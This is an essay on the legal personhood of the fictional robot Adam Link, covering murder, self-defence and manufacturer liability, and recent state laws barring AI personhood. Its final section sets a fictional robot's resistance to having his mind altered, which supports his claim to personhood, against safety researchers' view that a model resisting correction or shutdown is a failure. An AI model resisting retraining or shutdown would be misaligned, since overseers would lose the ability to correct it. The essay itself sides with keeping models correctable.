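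So a state could charge Adam without conceding that he is human, but it would have to concede that he has legal duties. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two theories of how much follows from that. On the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person, so Coyle, the 1964 prosecutor, treats Adam as one by accusing him of murder. On the bundle theory, personhood is a set of separate features, such as having basic rights or being liable for harm, and Adam could have some without the rest. The bundle theory describes the 1964 court better, because Adam gets a lawyer, a hearing and a duty not to kill, but the police were ready to dismantle him without asking anyone.

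Legal personhood would not settle whether Adam has moral status, whether he murdered Dr. Link, or whether someone else should be held responsible for the death.

### The 1964 verdict

If Adam is only a thing, charging him with murder makes no sense. If he is a legal person, the prosecution has to prove that he killed Dr. Link and meant to. It can't, because Dr. Link died when a shelf fell by accident, and a human defendant would be innocent on the same facts. The episode therefore never addresses whether a machine can form criminal intent.

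Coyle's theory of an inherited phobia would not support a murder conviction either. A man who lashed out in blind panic might be guilty of manslaughter, or of nothing if he had no control over his movements. And if the late Dr. Link built his own claustrophobia into a very strong machine and then tried to shut it in a crate, the culprit was Dr. Link himself, as a careless manufacturer.

The defendant's moral status matters more to the sentence than to the verdict, because destroying a being that grieves for its maker needs a much better reason than scrapping a machine, where the only loss is the owner's money.

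### Was the court only removing a danger?

A defender of the judge could reply that the murder charge was a formality, and that the court was really protecting the town from a robot that can bend iron bars. Governments often remove dangers without finding anyone guilty. Chesterman gives the examples of putting down a vicious dog and taking a faulty vehicle out of service, and adds that some countries detain children or mentally ill people who are dangerous but whom the law considers incapable of crime. This is the strongest argument for the 1964 court, since Adam really is that strong and did break Evie's arm.

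American law allows actions *in rem*, which are cases against objects. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) cites an 1828 case against 422 casks of wine and a 1941 case against packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness. Such a case gives the court control of the goods when their owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in them, but it doesn't make the goods responsible for anything.

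A similar hearing would have suited Adam better than a murder trial. The state would notify Nina, if she had inherited him, and would have to show that he was likely to hurt people in the future. Engineers would testify about his strength and wiring, and his reading of *Frankenstein* would hardly matter. The judge would have to consider supervision or confinement before considering destruction, and could review the order later.

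But a safety hearing would still have to decide what Adam is. A state may put down a dangerous dog, but it may only confine a dangerous patient, who remains a legal person. If Adam is more like the patient, the danger he poses justifies locking him up but not taking him apart.

### Self-defence in the remake

In the 1995 remake Adam did kill Dr. Link, so his state of mind matters. His lawyer, Cutler, could argue self-defence or that Adam acted involuntarily, but the two defences are hard to combine. Adam testifies that he was in a dreamlike state. Criminal law generally requires a voluntary act, so a human who killed while sleepwalking might escape conviction. But a sleepwalker isn't defending himself against anything, and if Adam acted like one, the prosecutor can more easily call the killing a malfunction.

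Cutler prefers self-defence. American law generally allows deadly force only against an imminent and unlawful threat of death or serious injury, and only when nothing milder would work.

Was Adam facing death? John Locke, whom Hubbard quotes in *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. On that view, wiping all of Adam's memories would end him even if his body kept walking and talking. But Dr. Link mainly wanted to remove the gentle side of Adam's character. People sometimes come out of brain injuries with very different personalities, and the law does not count them as dead. Cutler doesn't need to prove that Adam faced death, though, because a threat of serious injury is enough. A surgeon who destroyed a patient's capacity for kindness without consent would have seriously injured him.

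Necessity is harder to prove. Adam was strong enough to crash through a window, as he did soon afterwards, so he could probably have escaped without killing anyone. A jury would want to know whether he understood what was happening in time to choose escape.

Self-defence also requires that the threat be unlawful. On the night of the killing, everyone regarded Adam as property, and the owner of a machine may normally alter it. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, consider self-defence only for humans whom robots attack, and ask whether a law about force "by another person" covers a robot attacker. Adam's case raises the opposite question of whether the defender is a person, since the attacker plainly is.

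Alexander and colleagues distinguish corporate persons, which the law creates, from natural persons, whom it only recognises because they exist whether or not a court has noticed them. If Adam is a natural person, he already was one when Dr. Link opened him up, and the judge's later ruling only acknowledges it. He can then claim self-defence. If he is more like a company, his personhood begins with the ruling and he had no right to resist. But he also had no legal duty to spare Dr. Link, so the state would be punishing him for something that was not a crime when he did it. The state should not hold him to legal duties at the time of the killing while denying that he had rights then.

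American courts have done something like this to human beings. In 1855 Missouri tried Celia, an enslaved woman, for killing the owner who had repeatedly raped her. The judge refused to let the jury consider whether she had a right to resist him, and the state hanged her. Celia was undoubtedly a person, whereas Adam may not be, but her case shows that a court can hold someone fully responsible for a killing while denying her the defence that a free person would have.

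### Dr. Link and the contractor

Even if Adam is guilty, others may share the blame. Gless and Whalen-Bridge explain that prosecutors would usually have to show that a robot's makers or users were negligent or reckless, which means deciding how much care they owed and whether their carelessness caused the harm. Dr. Link looks careless because he knew how strong Adam was but worked on Adam's memory without making sure the robot could not wake up. If a lab assistant had died instead, Dr. Link would have been the obvious defendant.

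The defence contractor is a harder case. Paying for dangerous work is not normally a crime, even if the scientist badly needs the money. Gless and Whalen-Bridge describe a proposal by Thomas Weigend that would hold a corporation criminally liable for a robot's actions only if people acting for it were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot. By that standard, Cutler's memos about money would not be enough. He would need a memo showing that the company had set the method or the schedule, or had ignored a safety warning.

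If the conversion had succeeded, Adam could no longer have been a defendant. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* places the duties of war on people, not on their weapons, however autonomous, so the officers who sent Adam out would have answered for what he did.

Chesterman worries that legal personhood for machines would let people avoid this responsibility. If a robot can take the blame, its makers have a reason to shift their riskiest activities onto it. Something similar has happened with other artificial persons. A group of governments set up the International Tin Council to manage the tin market. When it ran out of money in 1985, its creditors could not make the governments pay, because the debts belonged to the Council. Adam owns nothing at all, so if Mina could sue only him for her father's death, she would get nothing.

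In the remake, though, the military would prefer the court to treat Adam as a thing. The risk that holding a machine responsible will shield others from liability is greatest in claims for money. In a criminal court, convicting Adam would not prevent the state from charging the contractor too, but it might make prosecutors less interested in doing so.

### What would make Adam a person?

Chesterman distinguishes two kinds of reason for making a machine a legal person. One is that it would be useful, as it is with companies, and the other is that the machine deserves it because of what it is. Lawyers have discussed the second kind of reason since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum's article on legal personhood for artificial intelligences compared the abilities of machines with those of people.

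Hubbard turns the idea into a three-part test of behaviour. The machine must interact with its surroundings and show complex thought and communication. It must have a sense of itself and care about carrying out a plan for its life. It must also be able to live among other persons, at least on terms of mutual self-interest. Hubbard argues that a machine that passes should own itself unless there is a very good reason to refuse. He leaves further rights, such as voting, for later.

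Adam reads, argues and testifies, so he easily passes the part about thought. He can also live among others, since he stays in a cell he could leave. His sense of self is clearer in the 1995 version. Hubbard requires a machine to care about surviving and to have some purpose beyond that, and in the remake Adam refuses to run away because he wants people to accept him. Giving up his life to save somebody doesn't count against him, since humans who do the same also had plans for their lives.

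Emerson, the prosecutor who compared Adam to a photocopier, would say that a machine could do all this without caring about anything. Hubbard partly agrees, comparing the robots of 2011 to thermostats, which work towards a set temperature without caring whether they reach it. But he judges caring by behaviour too, so a sufficiently good imitation would pass. Chesterman cites experiments in which people were more likely to attribute human qualities to a machine if it had a humanlike body, spoke naturally or just had a name. Adam has all three, which is a reason to discount some of Mina's testimony.

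Chesterman thinks a legal system could make machines persons but doubts that it should. He thinks the most likely beneficiaries would be producers and users who escaped liability. That is a good argument against giving every self-driving car legal personhood like a company's, but it is weaker against Adam, whose claim doesn't depend on being useful to anyone.

One of Chesterman's examples helps Adam. A New York appeals court refused to free captive chimpanzees partly because they could not bear legal duties. Chesterman finds this odd, since babies can't bear them either. But a court that accepted the reasoning could not use it against Adam while trying him for breaking a legal duty.

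### What would punishment achieve?

The traditional objection to convicting robots is that criminal guilt is personal and requires free will. Gless and Whalen-Bridge call this "at best a weak argument", because criminal law has changed before and can change again. They find it more useful to ask whether punishing a robot would serve any purpose.

Deterrence probably would not work in the usual way. The threat of prison is meant for people who know a rule and are tempted to break it, whereas an engineer can correct a machine that gets the rule wrong. A public conviction might frighten manufacturers into taking more care, but Adam's manufacturer is dead and there are no other robots to warn. Keeping Adam away from people might protect them, but a court could order that without convicting him.

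Chesterman suggests that a machine's crimes might be errors to debug rather than sins to punish. In the 1995 episode, rehabilitating Adam this way would mean altering his personality until he was safe, which is close to what Dr. Link was doing when Adam killed him. If Dr. Link's erasure was a serious injury, it would still be harmful when ordered by a judge.

Gless and Whalen-Bridge see more promise in conviction as a form of communication. In a trial, the court tells victims that somebody wronged them and that they were not merely unlucky. A robot that can explain its choices and change its behaviour could take part in this process, even without feeling remorse. They admit that the public might see no point in a trial without real punishment.

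Adam is about as good a candidate for trial as anyone could invent, because he can describe the killing and play back his memory of it. Mina has already forgiven him, but she still has an interest in hearing in public how her father died and who was paying for the work. That is a better reason to try Adam than any effect punishment would have on him.

### The law in 2026

The judge who let Adam stand trial in 1995 could not make the same ruling in some American states today. Alexander and colleagues found that AI systems are legal objects wherever legislation or courts have settled the matter, and several states have begun to put this in statute. Idaho did so first, in 2022. Utah followed with the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, weather, plants and astronomical objects,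 among other things. The sponsor of Utah's law said it identified personhood with human beings, "and that's it," but Liebman points out that both states still treat companies as persons.

Tennessee's April 2026 law applies most clearly to Adam. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, "person" in the state's code no longer includes artificial intelligence, software, computer hardware "or any type of machine." Cutler could not avoid this exclusion by arguing that Adam is more than a computer program.

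Counts of these laws vary. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists North Dakota as having enacted one, but Liebman explains that its legislators removed the ban and passed only a general definition of "person". The Regulatory Review also reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 to 2 in March, and that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court. The challenge was still pending in June.

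The sponsors' main worry is the one Chesterman raised. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes the Ohio bill as an attempt to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* also declares AI systems nonsentient. In September 2026 a Kentucky legislator proposed a similar law to stop people using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

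A legislature can sensibly keep humans responsible without deciding what machines can feel. Tony Rost's article in The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance of AI with some inner experience within a decade. Rost proposes that laws about what machines can feel expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding trigger a review. Neither proposal would change today's liability rules.

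A law like Tennessee's would probably have saved Adam from the 1964 conviction, because a machine that is not a person cannot be a murderer. But it would also have let the police dismantle him as they first intended, unless Nina could stop them as his owner.

### Model welfare and control

The companies that build AI now argue about moral status too. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and that the company is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks they are not conscious and cannot suffer. He also argues, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a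 dangerous mistake* (2026), that models will become very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters.

In the remake, Adam's resistance to alteration supports his claim to be a person, and Hubbard's test requires a machine to care about its own survival. AI safety researchers, by contrast, generally want to be able to correct a model, retrain it or switch it off. They count resistance as a failure because a model with dangerous aims could resist just as Adam did. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) include losing control of AI among the legal problems with personhood, and think that granting personhood to today's leading systems would be disastrous. Suleyman's warning applies more strongly to training a model to value itself than to a rule for customers. Anthropic can forbid cruelty to Claude without teaching Claude to defend its own existence, although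 later models may well learn about the rule from their training data.
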